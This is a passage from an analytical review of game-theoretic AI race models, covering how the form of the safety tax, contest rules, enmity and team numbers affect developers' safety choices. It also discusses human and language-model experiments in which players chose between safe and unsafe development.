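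A delay is an additive tax when capability grows linearly and a proportional tax when it grows exponentially. If capability grows by one unit a year, a three-month delay lowers every team's capability by 0.25 units. If capability doubles every six months, the same delay lowers it by 29%.

The contest rule can hide the form of the tax. The logit rule is the same as the share rule applied to the exponential of performance:

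$$q_A = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-k(p_A-p_B))} = \frac{\exp(kp_A)}{\exp(kp_A)+\exp(kp_B)}.$$

If performance is additive, its exponential splits into two factors:

$$\exp\bigl(k(c-ts)\bigr) = \exp(kc)\cdot\exp(-kts).$$

In a share contest, the first factor acts as the team's capability, and the second is the fraction left after the cost of safety. Subtracting a cost under the logit rule is therefore the same as applying a multiplicative tax under the share rule. The remaining fraction is $\exp(-kts)$ instead of $1 - ts$, so each extra unit of safety removes the same proportion of what is left. With $t = 1$, a safety level of 0.1 reduces capability by about 10% if $k = 1$ and 63% if $k = 10$. If the only options are $s = 0$ and $s = 1$, the tax is exactly proportional.

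In Gan's racing model, labs lose months to safety, and only the differences between their arrival dates affect who wins the prize. He notes that among the contest rules studied by Stergios Skaperdas (1996), only the logit rule leaves the odds unchanged when every contestant's effort rises by the same amount. In his baseline, each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. The odds would be the same in a share contest between labs whose capability doubled about every nine months. The race is therefore the same whether his labs are described as losing a fixed number of months or a fixed fraction of their capability.

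### Combining a tax with a contest rule

Because of this equivalence, the form of the tax tells a reader little until the contest rule is known as well. Take two teams that both have capability $c$ and know it. Their equilibrium safety levels, with the usual ceiling of 1, are:

| | Logit rule | Share rule |
|---|---|---|
| Additive tax | $\dfrac{2}{k\,e\,t}$ | $\dfrac{2c}{t\,(2+e)}$ |
| Multiplicative tax | $\dfrac{2}{k\,e\,t\,c}$ | $\dfrac{2}{t\,(2+e)}$ |

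Let $e = t = 1$ and $k = 4$, and suppose both teams' capability doubles from 1 to 2. An additive tax under the logit rule leaves their safety level at 1/2, and a multiplicative tax under the share rule leaves it at 2/3. An additive tax under the share rule raises it from 2/3 to 1, because the tax is now a smaller share of total performance. A multiplicative tax under the logit rule lowers it from 1/2 to 1/4, because each precaution now reduces performance by twice as much and the logit rule penalises every unit lost.

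Emery-Xu and colleagues use the combination in the top left corner, so in their model general progress does not change how two equal rivals behave. The fixed-budget race with linear output, in the bottom right corner, has the same property for a different reason. But fixed budgets do not guarantee this neutrality. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where firms also divide scarce resources, giving every firm more resources can raise or lower the risk of doom, depending on the number of firms.

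In this example, a tax that grows faster than capability always makes progress dangerous. Under the share rule, the safety level is $2c^{1-\gamma}/(t(2+e))$. With $\gamma = 2$, it falls from 2/3 to 1/3 when capability doubles, and to 1/6 when capability doubles again.

Jensen and colleagues can represent all these cases with one parameter, $\theta$, which sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. In their example, where $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, a developer needs four times as much compute to double its performance. The compute it needs to keep its system equally safe depends on $\theta$:

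| $\theta$ | Extra safety compute needed when performance doubles | Corresponding form |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A fixed amount |
| 1 | 4 times as much | A fixed share of compute |
| 2 | 16 times as much | Faster than capability |

The middle row is the point at which the price of compute stops affecting safety in their simulations. Whether expensive compute improves safety therefore depends on the form of the tax. It does if $\theta > \alpha/\beta$, meaning that the share of compute that safety requires rises as systems improve.

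### Which predictions survive?

The effect of enmity holds under both forms. To see why, let $G$ be the rise in a team's chance of winning for each unit of safety it gives up. In a symmetric equilibrium,

$$s\,e\,G = \frac{1}{n}.$$

The form of the tax affects only $G$, which is $t/\mu$ with additive performance and $t(n-1)/(n(1-ts))$ with multiplicative performance. If enmity rises, $sG$ has to fall. Safety then falls too, provided that giving up a unit of safety gains at least as much at high safety levels as at low ones, and both forms meet this condition. Emery-Xu and colleagues, using the logit rule, likewise find that greater enmity does not raise safety in any of their three information cases.

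The size of enmity's effect on safety depends on the form of the cost. With five teams and $\mu = t = 1$, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles safety under the additive form, from 20% to 40%, but raises it only to 33% under the multiplicative form. Policies that reduce enmity may therefore achieve less than the additive form suggests.

The choice between the two forms affects how much a windfall clause helps. Bova and colleagues add the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' race, where it changes what teams get from winning and losing but not how safety affects performance. In the earlier example, a promise to donate half the prize lowers the effective enmity between A and B from 0.5 to 0.29. This raises A's safety from 0.6 to 1 under subtraction, but only from 0.33 to 0.47 under the multiplicative form. A's expected payoff rises by 0.28 under subtraction and by 0.08 under the multiplicative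 form.

More teams also mean less safety under both forms of the cost when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Gan tests a related prediction by changing how the danger depends on the number of labs. In his baseline, the danger at a given research share does not depend on the number of labs, but adding labs makes them race harder. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. If each lab instead carries a fixed amount of danger, adding labs can lead each one to do less capability research, but the total danger still rises with each added lab, up to five.

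### Published checks are scarce

Few published studies solve the same race under more than one form of the tax. Emery-Xu and colleagues vary the contest rule but keep the subtraction. Jensen and colleagues come closer by varying $\theta$, and they also change whose failure can cause a disaster. In their simulations, their first two claims, about a common price of compute and a large subsidy to one developer, hold under both rules for disaster, but not all of their claims about whom to help with a smaller subsidy do. Gan varies the prize, the length of the takeoff period and the mix of dangers, but not how the returns to safety research diminish, and he says his checks do not cover every possible safety technology.

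There is also little theory about which form is right. Young (2026) argues in *What Is the Alignment Tax?* that researchers have discussed the tax widely without characterising it formally, and derives a tax rate from a model's internal representations. Young treats safety and capability as directions in the space of those representations, and defines the rate as the square of the safety direction's projection onto the capability directions. If the safety direction is at right angles to the capability directions, the rate is 0 and safety does not reduce capability. The rate is one half at 45 degrees, and 1 if the safety direction lies entirely within the capability directions. The result assumes that models represent these properties linearly. It also describes the trade-off for one AI model at a time, so using it in a race model would require a further assumption about how the angle changes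 as systems become more capable.

The most general published result concerns when firms stop developing a dangerous technology, not how much safety they choose. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each compare the percentage growth in their profits from further progress with the hazard rate of a disaster. If each firm sees at once when its rival stops, the firms develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, and no further than a firm would if it always believed its rival was about to stop. The proof requires, among other conditions, that a rival's progress never reduces the percentage gain from a firm's own progress. That condition holds whether the rival's progress subtracts a fixed amount or a fixed percentage from the firm's profits.

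The limits hold in both cases, but the outcome between them can differ. Suppose the hazard rate is 20% a year and a firm without a rival earns $2 + c$ after $c$ years of development. It stops after three years, when another year would add 20% to its profits. If each year of a rival's progress subtracts 0.25 from those profits, two level firms have smaller profits to begin with, so another year of progress adds a larger percentage. They may continue for up to four years. If the rival's progress instead takes a fixed percentage, the percentage gain from another year is the same as for a monopolist, and the firms go exactly as far as a monopolist would. (In the first case, the subtraction has to level off eventually, because the proof requires profits to stay positive.)

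## Why do some models predict full safety or none?

In some race models developers take every precaution or none, while in others they settle somewhere in between. A linear trade-off, in which each unit of safety reduces performance by the same amount, does not by itself explain the extreme predictions. Armstrong and colleagues assume a linear trade-off, and the teams in their model often choose intermediate safety levels. The shape of the payoff also matters, because performance is only useful to a team if it wins with a system that works.

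### A linear trade-off with a best point in the middle

Suppose a team's chance of winning falls in a straight line from 80% with no precautions to 20% with full precautions. If the team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, its expected payoff is its safety level multiplied by its chance of winning. The last two columns of the table show a team that instead values winning and safety separately and adds them up, giving safety a weight of 0.5 or 0.7. (Unless a sentence credits them to a source, the examples and calculations in this section are original.)

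| Safety level $s$ | Chance of winning $q$ | $s \times q$ | $q + 0.5s$ | $q + 0.7s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0 | **0.80** | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 65% | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 0.75 | 35% | **0.26** | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.20 | 0.70 | **0.90** |

When a team's payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by the value of victory, the best safety level is exactly 2/3. Each further cut in safety gains the team less than an equal cut before it. A team at full safety that drops a quarter of its precautions makes victory worth 25% less, but its chance of winning rises from 20% to 35%, an increase of 75%. A team at 0.25 that drops its remaining precautions raises its chance from 65% to 80% but makes victory worth nothing.

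When the payoff is a sum, the benefit and the drawback of adding a unit of safety are the same at every level of safety. If the first unit is worth adding, then every unit is. The team therefore switches from no safety to full safety as the weight on safety passes 0.6.

A product can still lead to an extreme choice if its maximum lies at the edge of the range of safety levels. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, a leader takes full precautions once its lead is larger than its enmity. Two teams with equal capabilities take none, because even the smallest cut in safety would put either team ahead.

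### Where extreme choices come from

Some models predict extremes because their payoff is linear in the level of safety chosen. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), an economy's security payoff is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Alignment slows the growth of capability, so each economy cuts alignment to the minimum viable level. This result follows almost directly from the assumed payoff, which includes no benefit from safety.

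Safety spending may also have no effect until it reaches a minimum. Suppose a system is safe with probability 0.6 by default and 0.9 if the team builds a secure test facility, and a partly built facility adds no safety. The team faces an equally funded rival that spends nothing on safety, and its chance of winning is its share of total performance. Its payoff is its chance of winning times the probability that its system is safe. If the facility takes 30% of the team's budget, building it raises the payoff from 0.30 to 0.37. If it takes 60%, building it lowers the payoff to 0.26. The team therefore either pays for the whole facility or spends nothing on safety. Similarly, if the hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* jumps at the safety threshold, only a full return to the threshold removes the jump.

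Increasing returns can have the same effect without a sharp threshold. Let $x$ be the share of a full safety programme that a team completes, and let

$$s = 0.5 + 0.5x^2,$$

so that the first half of the programme brings only a quarter of the improvement. If completing the programme lowers the team's chance of winning from 80% to 20% in a straight line, the team does best to skip it entirely. If the chance falls only from 60% to 40%, the team does best to complete it. With diminishing returns, such as $s = 0.5 + 0.5\sqrt{x}$, the team in the first case would complete about 17% of the programme.

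But increasing returns don't always lead to full safety or none. If a system without precautions were certain to fail, so that $s = x^2$, the same team would complete 89% of the programme.

Published race models often assume diminishing returns. In Gan's baseline, half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute used for safety, so quadrupling that share makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. Tan also assumes diminishing returns in a proposed extension where developers choose how much to invest in safety research. The intermediate research share in Gan's racing model depends on a related condition, that each further month of delay reduces the hazard by less than the month before. Gan notes that this condition holds in his baseline but not in every calibration.

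Finally, a model may offer only two options. If a team in the first table could choose only $s = 0$ or $s = 1$, it would choose full safety and get 0.20, although a safety level of 2/3 would give it 0.27. *To regulate or not* gives teams this kind of choice in each round.

### Race or pause

Roussel and colleagues study a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. In their model, two states each choose once between two options, racing with a safety level of 0.85 or pausing with a safety level of 1. The 15% risk from racing is a judgment based on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

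A state that races gets a boost of

$$B = \frac{1-s}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is technological uncertainty. Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by $e^B$. As before, the winner of a safe race gets 1, the loser gets $1 - W$, and a disaster costs each state $C$.

Let $P$ be a state's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. Roussel and colleagues show that self-interest favours pausing under these conditions:

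$$\text{if the rival pauses: } C \ge \frac{W(1-P)(1-e^{-B})}{1-s} - 1,$$

$$\text{if the rival races: } C \ge \frac{sW(1-P)(e^{B}-1)}{1-s} - 1.$$

The table applies these formulas to two equally capable states, using the three combinations of $W$ and $\sigma$ that Roussel and colleagues examine.

| $W$ | $\sigma$ | Pausing is best against a pausing rival from | Pausing is best against a racing rival from |
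|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | $C = 1.6$ | $C = 8.9$ |
| 1 | 0.2 | $C = 0.8$ | $C = 2.2$ |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | $C = 0.8$ | $C = 5.9$ |

In the first row, both states race if a disaster is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Preemption. If a disaster is more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause, which they call Safe Harmony. In between, each state wants to do whatever the other does, so the result depends on trust.

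In a fourth outcome, Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. This requires a large enough lead. With $W = 1$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and a lead of 0.2, it happens when $C$ is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The leader still has a 62% chance of winning, so it would rather let the laggard race than add to the danger by racing too. When $C$ is above about 3.6, both states pause. A clear lead can make a pause more secure than equality does, because the leader will pause whatever its rival does.

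Roussel and colleagues argue that states' perceived cost of disaster is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the government AI safety institutes that followed. These are evidence of growing concern, but they don't show how any government would weigh a disaster against a rival's victory. The model's payoffs also make pausing look more attractive than a permanent ban would, because even if both states pause, one eventually wins with a perfectly safe superintelligence.

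### What the restriction to two options does

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that safety could be a continuous choice, but they think two options better reflect how governments decide. They suggest that a third option, continuing development with more safety, might be rational under very specific circumstances. But in their own model, such an option can undermine a pause over a considerable range.

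In a race between two equal states with $W = 1$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $C = 2$, if one pauses, the other expects 0.50 from pausing and 0.45 from racing, so it pauses too. If it can also choose a safety level of 0.95, that choice raises its chance of winning to 62% and its expected payoff to 0.53. Adding this option raises the minimum $C$ for a stable mutual pause from 1.6 to 2.9.

Small departures from a pause are more tempting than large ones because the first gains in speed are the most valuable. Cutting safety by 5 percentage points raises a state's chance of winning by 2.4 points for each point of added risk, compared with 2.1 points for a 15-point cut. If states can choose any safety level, a mutual pause requires $C$ to be at least 4.

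The restriction also affects the rest of the prediction. With a continuous choice, the model becomes the logit version of the subtraction model, which Emery-Xu and colleagues proved has exactly one equilibrium. The next table compares the two versions for the same equal states.

| Cost of disaster $C$ | Only racing or pausing | Any safety level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race: 15% risk | Both choose 0.4: 60% risk |
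| 2 | Both race or both pause: 15% or 0% | Both choose 0.6: 40% risk |
| 6 | Both race or both pause: 15% or 0% | Both choose full safety: 0% |
| 10 | Both pause: 0% | Both choose full safety: 0% |

When $C$ is low, the two-option model understates the danger because it doesn't let racing states cut their safety below 0.85. When $C$ is 6, it creates a trust problem that disappears if states can choose any level of safety. Two states racing at 0.85 would then each gain by adding a little safety, and would continue until both reached full safety.

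Which version is more realistic depends partly on what states can verify. If inspectors could detect any work on superintelligence but could not measure how careful it was, a state could not easily cheat by a small amount, and the two-option model would be a reasonable approximation. If some development continued under a treaty, small cuts in safety might be hard to detect.

### People in a two-option race

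In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested whether people behave as two-option models predict. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Most of those excluded had run out of time or failed a test of the rules.

Participants played in pairs, each in the role of a company. In every round, they chose safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental currency, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

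A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players who lost the race faced no such risk.

The table shows how often participants chose unsafe development from the second round on. The last column gives the predictions of Domingos and Han's evolutionary model at its main reference setting, as reported in *Humans Are More Diverse*. The model has four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that start either safe or unsafe and then copy the rival's last move.

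| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices by people | Unsafe choices in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 99.2% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 1.9% |

The model goes suddenly from almost entirely unsafe to almost entirely safe, while people stay near the middle. This change comes partly from the rule that losers face no setback. At a maximum risk of 90%, a player who starts safe and then copies an unsafe rival stays half a step behind, keeps the earnings from each round and avoids the risk. To bring the model closer to people's behaviour, Domingos and Han had to assume that players respond much more weakly to differences in earnings and try other strategies at random more often.

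Domingos and Han preregistered a comparison between the 60% and 90% risks and found no difference. They added the 10% treatment after seeing that people did not behave as their original model predicted. Participants chose unsafe development more often in that treatment, but the evidence that the lower risk caused this is weak. The treatments ran at different times, and South Africans made up 69% of participants at the 10% risk but 23% at the 60% risk. The treatment's effect was not statistically significant once the analysis accounted for nationality and other characteristics.

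### How strong is the effect of falling behind?

The rival's last move predicted a player's choice better than the level of risk did. In the most detailed analysis, the odds that a player who had just chosen safe development would switch to unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe development. If the player's chance of switching would otherwise be 50%, this raises it to about 65%.

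The effect of falling behind, which gives the study its title, is less certain. When both players had just chosen safe development, each additional step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This estimate was barely significant ($p = 0.048$), and it lost significance when the analysis excluded players' first-round choices ($p = 0.113$). Among players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe rival, the estimated effect was reversed, and those further ahead were more likely to choose unsafe development again.

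A player's position also depends partly on their earlier choices. Players get ahead by choosing unsafe development, so the leaders include many people who tend to choose it whatever their position. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, winners chose it 16 percentage points more often than losers. An experiment would have to put players ahead or behind at random to isolate the effect of falling behind.

### Language models in the same race

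The August 2026 study *Humans Are More Diverse* had seven language models play the same game, each against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and from 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models.

Individual models also behaved more uniformly than people did. The researchers grouped similar sequences of moves into eleven common patterns, and people used all of them. Three mostly safe patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's play, and two patterns covered all of Claude Opus 5's. Claude Opus 5 nearly always chose unsafe development when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, so its average of 33% isn't typical of races at either level.

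That policy makes some sense for a model that plays against itself. Domingos and Han calculate that the maximum risk must be below about 13% for two players who always choose unsafe development to earn more than two who never do. The results don't show whether Claude Opus 5 calculated this.

The human sample varies more than each model's sample partly because it contains hundreds of different people, whereas each model's sample contains repeated runs of one system with the same instructions. Runs of a single model would probably vary less than a group of people even if the model's average behaviour matched the human average exactly. The title's claim about "frontier" models is too broad, since four of the seven models were lightweight versions from the nano and Flash-Lite lines.

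The models' choices depended heavily on the prompt. The researchers added a description of the company's executive to it, in six versions ranging from cautious to risk-seeking. Moving from the most cautious version to the most risk-seeking raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points in the seven models tested this way, some of which were outside the main comparison. People's risk tolerance, measured before the race, had almost no relation to their choices.

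A model may also make a plausible sequence of moves while understanding the game poorly. The researchers tested understanding in detail for one further model, the small Qwen2.5-7B. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those about how a move would change the state of the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs. The seven models in the main comparison may understand the game much better, but the researchers did not give them the same test.

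### From players to developers

In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, the threat that a rival will start racing too can help sustain a mutual slowdown. Participants in the human experiment did tend to follow a rival's unsafe choice with one of their own, without being told to. Domingos and Han caution that this is an association, because a player's current choice depends on the whole history of the race.

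The experiment is much weaker evidence of how much safety a developer would choose. Participants had two minutes for each decision, could not talk to their rivals, and risked only their own small earnings. A developer's decision involves many people and may be subject to regulation, and a disaster could harm people who had no part in the race. A company can also choose how thoroughly to test a system, whereas participants could vary their caution only by alternating between two fixed options.

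How a language model plays a game is evidence about that model under a particular prompt. This evidence would be more directly relevant if a developer let such a model make safety decisions, but even then the developer's instructions could matter more than how the model usually plays.

Neither study can show how large the safety tax is for real developers, because the experimenters set it themselves, making safe development a third slower than unsafe development in every treatment. An experiment that varied the speed of safe development would test more directly how players respond to the safety tax.

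## How costly can safety become before every developer cuts it?

The experimenters kept the safety tax fixed, but a modeller can raise it step by step and note when teams stop paying. A critical tax is the tax size at which a safe or unsafe equilibrium appears or disappears. Whether safety then collapses or declines slowly depends on whether teams can give up a little of it at a time. (Unless a sentence credits them to a source, the formulas and numbers in this section, including all the tables, are original calculations.)

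### Two conditions for safety

Take two equal teams with two options each. The safe option removes all risk. The unsafe option performs better, but a team that wins with it avoids disaster only with probability $q$. (Earlier formulas used $q$ for a chance of winning. Here it is the safety level of the unsafe option.) Enmity is 1, so a team gains something only if it wins and no disaster follows. Let $w$ be a safe team's chance of beating an unsafe one. The payoffs are:

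| Own choice | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | $1/2$ | $w$ |
| Unsafe | $(1-w)\,q$ | $q/2$ |

The tax matters only through $w$, which falls as the tax rises. If both teams are safe, the tax puts neither behind the other, so they always do better than two unsafe teams.

Safety is the best reply to an unsafe rival if

$$w \ge \frac q2,$$

and the best reply to a safe rival if

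$$\frac12 \ge (1-w)\,q, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad w \ge 1 - \frac{1}{2q}.$$

Suppose the unsafe option leads to disaster one time in five, so $q = 0.8$. The first condition then requires $w$ to be at least 40%, and the second requires at least 37.5%. The first is always harder to meet. Choosing safety lowers a team's chance of winning by the same number of percentage points in both cases, but a team facing an unsafe rival starts with a lower chance, so it loses a larger fraction of it.

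### From chances to taxes

The next table converts these two values of $w$ into critical taxes for $q = 0.8$.

| How teams pay for safety | Safe team's chance $w$ | Safety is the best reply to an unsafe rival up to | Safety is the best reply to a safe rival up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed subtraction from capability | $(1-t)^2/2$ | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Share of capability | $(1-t)/2$ | 20% | 25% |
| Share of budget | $(1-t)/(2-t)$ | 33% | 40% |
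| Delay of $D$ months | $\frac12\exp(-D/24)$ | 5.4 months | 6.9 months |

In the first two rows, each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, no team knows its own capability or its rival's, and the team with the better performance always wins. In the third row, the teams have equal budgets, performance is proportional to the budget left after safety spending, and each team's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The last row uses the earlier formula for a fixed test and assumes that each team takes 24 months on average to make a breakthrough.

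The contest rule explains why teams seem to tolerate a higher tax when it comes out of a budget. A 20% tax lowers performance by 20% in both the second and third rows, but it reduces the safe team's chance of winning to 40% if the better performance is certain to win, and only to 44% under the share rule.

The critical delay is proportional to the average time a breakthrough takes. If that time were six months instead of 24, teams would tolerate a test of only 1.3 to 1.7 months. They would tolerate more lost time if safety slowed all their work instead of adding a test at the end. If breakthroughs took an average of 24 months at full speed, the first condition would hold until safe work took 50% longer, an average loss of 12 months.

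### The zone where expectations decide

The two critical taxes divide the possible taxes into three zones. With a tax on a share of capability, the zones are:

- below 20%, where both teams choose safety whatever they expect of each other,
- between 20% and 25%, where two safe teams and two unsafe teams are both in equilibrium,
- above 25%, where both teams choose the unsafe option, although both would be better off if both were safe.

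In the middle zone, each team wants to do what its rival does. How confident it must be that the rival will choose safety depends on the tax:

| Tax | Safety is the better choice if the rival is safe with a probability of at least |
|---|---|
| 21% | 24% |
| 22% | 45% |
| 23% | 65% |
| 24% | 83% |

At a tax of 23%, a team that considers its rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe drops its precautions. At the same tax, the team keeps them if an inspection convinces it that its rival is 70% likely to be safe. At 26%, even a team that is certain its rival will be safe drops its precautions, because it expects a payoff of 0.504 from the unsafe option and 0.500 from the safe one. Only a lower tax or a penalty for unsafe development would change its choice.

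What each team expects of the other can also depend on past behaviour. If the tax starts low and gradually rises, two safe teams may stay safe until it reaches 25%. Both then become unsafe, and the probability of disaster jumps from 0 to 20%. Lowering the tax to 22% might not restore safety, because each team now expects the other to be unsafe. The unsafe equilibrium disappears only when the tax falls below 20%.

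When teams copy successful teams instead of calculating, there is a single tipping point. Under the imitation test in *To regulate or not*, safety spreads if the tax is below about 22% and disappears if it is higher.

Fudenberg and Koh find the same three zones for firms that race or pace, but in their model changes in the hazard move firms between zones. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports similar zones in its game, assuming each player is either safe in every round or unsafe in every round. The only equilibrium is for both players to be unsafe if the maximum risk is below 51.5%, and for both to be safe if it is above 92.1%. Between those values, both outcomes are equilibria. A safe player in that game always loses to an unsafe one, so $w = 0$, and the conditions above would put the boundaries at 50% and 100%. The published boundaries differ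 because players also earn a little in each round and the loser keeps those earnings.

The experiment's 60% and 90% treatments both fall in the middle zone, which might help explain why people behaved so similarly in them. But the 10% treatment is well inside the unsafe zone, and participants still chose safety more than a third of the time, so the zones do not predict well how individuals play.

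The safe equilibrium also depends on players being unable to change course. Domingos and Han show that once players can respond to each other, always choosing safety is not an equilibrium at any of their three risk levels. Against a player who is always safe, a rival can choose unsafe development once, gain half a step, and play safe afterwards. The rival wins the whole prize and, in a nine-round race, takes on only a ninth of the maximum risk. At a maximum risk of 90%, the only equilibrium strategy among the four they consider is to start safe and then copy the rival's last move. Real developers can also cut corners briefly, so an assurance about a rival would have to cover the whole race.

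### Why safety can survive a higher tax when the danger is greater

When the tax is a share of capability, the two critical taxes simplify to

$$t = 1 - q \qquad \text{and} \qquad t = \frac1q - 1.$$

The first is exactly the probability that the unsafe option causes a disaster:

| Risk from the unsafe option | Safety is the only equilibrium below | Two safe teams are in equilibrium up to |
|---|---|---|
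| 5% | 5% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | Any tax |

A team that drops its precautions wins more often, but each victory is worth less because it may end in disaster. If the risk of disaster is 5%, a small improvement in the odds of winning makes up for this loss. If the risk is 50%, a team with a safe rival has nothing to gain even if dropping its precautions would guarantee victory, because its chance of a safe victory would be 50%, the same as if both teams were safe.

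The same pattern holds for the other forms of the tax. With $q = 0.5$, both teams choosing safety is the only equilibrium up to a fixed subtraction of 0.29, a budget share of 67% or a delay of 16.6 months. Above those limits, it remains an equilibrium however high the tax is, but both teams choosing to be unsafe is also an equilibrium.

A more dangerous technology can therefore lead to a safer race. At a tax of 30%, teams will use an unsafe option that carries a 20% risk but not one that carries a 50% risk. At a tax of 60%, teams that distrust each other may choose the unsafe option even when the risk is 50%.

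These thresholds depend on how much risk developers think they face. If the true risk is 20% but both teams think it is 5%, they give up safety at any tax above 5.3% and face the full 20% risk.

### When teams can choose any level of safety

The collapse at 25% happens because the teams have only two options. If they can choose any safety level between 0 and 1, they give up safety gradually. The tax size $t$ is then the performance lost per unit of safety, so raising safety from 0.8 to 1 under a fixed subtraction lowers performance by $0.2t$.

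By the formulas derived earlier for teams that don't know any team's capability, all teams choose full safety as long as

$$\text{additive: } t \le \frac{\mu}{en}, \qquad \text{multiplicative: } t \le \frac{1}{1+e(n-1)}.$$

With two teams and $e = \mu = 1$, both limits are 0.5. Above 0.5, each team chooses a safety level of $1/(2t)$. The table compares this with the two-option game under a fixed subtraction, where the unsafe option again has a safety level of 0.8.

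| Tax per unit of safety | Probability of disaster with two options | Probability of disaster with any safety level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0% or 20% | 17% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 29% |
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 20% | 75% |

When teams can choose any level of safety, it no longer drops suddenly, but there is also no limit on how careless a team can be. Teams also start cutting slightly earlier. In the two-option game, a team that cuts must give up a fifth of its safety at once, so safety remains the only equilibrium until the tax reaches 0.53 per unit. A team that can make a very small cut does so as soon as the tax passes 0.5.

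Safety can also decline over time. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which each team reduces its precautions slightly in response to the others until no team gains by cutting further. Suppose two teams start at full safety when the tax is 1, and each repeatedly chooses its best reply to the other's last safety level. Their safety levels fall from 100% to 82%, then to 70%, 62% and 57%, and approach 50%.

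If each team knows its own capability, the developers don't all start cutting at the same tax. Under a fixed subtraction, a team takes full precautions only if its capability is at least

$$t\,\bigl(1 + e(n-1)\bigr).$$

With two teams and $e = \mu = 1$, any tax above zero makes the weakest possible teams cut safety. At a tax of 0.25, teams with a capability below 0.5 cut safety and stronger teams do not. Every team cuts safety only when the tax is above 0.5. Under the multiplicative form, no team cuts safety until the tax passes 0.5, and then all of them do.

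### What moves the thresholds

The critical tax falls as the number of teams grows. In the continuous case with $e = \mu = 1$, going from two teams to five lowers it from 0.5 to 0.2 under both forms. The next table shows the effect in the two-option game with $q = 0.8$. The first number in each cell is the lowest tax at which all teams developing unsafely is an equilibrium, and the second is the highest tax at which all teams developing safely is an equilibrium.

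| How teams pay for safety | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed subtraction from capability | 0.11 and 0.13 | 0.044 and 0.050 |
| Share of capability | 20% and 25% | 5.4% and 6.3% |
| Share of budget | 33% and 40% | 24% and 25% |
| Delay | 5.4 and 6.9 months | 1.3 and 1.5 months |

The budget row changes least, again because of the share rule. In the other rows, a safe team among unsafe ones has to finish ahead of all four rivals despite its handicap, and each additional rival lowers its chance of winning.

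Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that consolidation, which reduces the number of firms, can improve welfare in some environments.

Lower enmity raises the critical tax. With two teams and continuous choice, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises the critical tax from 0.5 to 1 under the additive form, but only to 0.67 under the multiplicative form. In the two-option game with a tax on a share of capability, the same reduction raises the lower threshold from 20% to 33% and the upper one from 25% to 67%. For example, at a tax of 50%, a team with a safe rival now expects a payoff of 0.75 from safety and 0.725 from the unsafe option, because losing to a safe rival is worth 0.5. Lower enmity therefore greatly widens the range of taxes at which a team's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do, and at which assurances about the rival are useful.

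Decisiveness lowers the critical tax, by an amount that depends on what the teams know. Emery-Xu and colleagues solve the additive race for two teams that know no capabilities and face the logit rule. From their formula, the critical tax is

$$t = \frac{\mu}{2eP},$$

where $P$ is the probability that a team's capability still lies between 0 and $\mu$ after a random shock that represents luck in research. When decisiveness $k$ is low, luck is important and often pushes the result outside that range, so $P$ is small and teams tolerate a high tax. As $k$ grows, $P$ approaches 1. The table sets $e = \mu = 1$ and adds the critical tax for two teams that know they are equally capable, which is $2/(ke)$.

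| Decisiveness $k$ | Critical tax if capabilities are unknown | Critical tax if the teams know they are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.08 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 0 |

When the tax is below the critical level, risk is zero, so a race can become somewhat more decisive without visibly affecting safety. At a tax of 0.6, teams that don't know their capabilities take full precautions at $k = 5$ but not at $k = 10$.

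## Does cheaper safety make the race safer?

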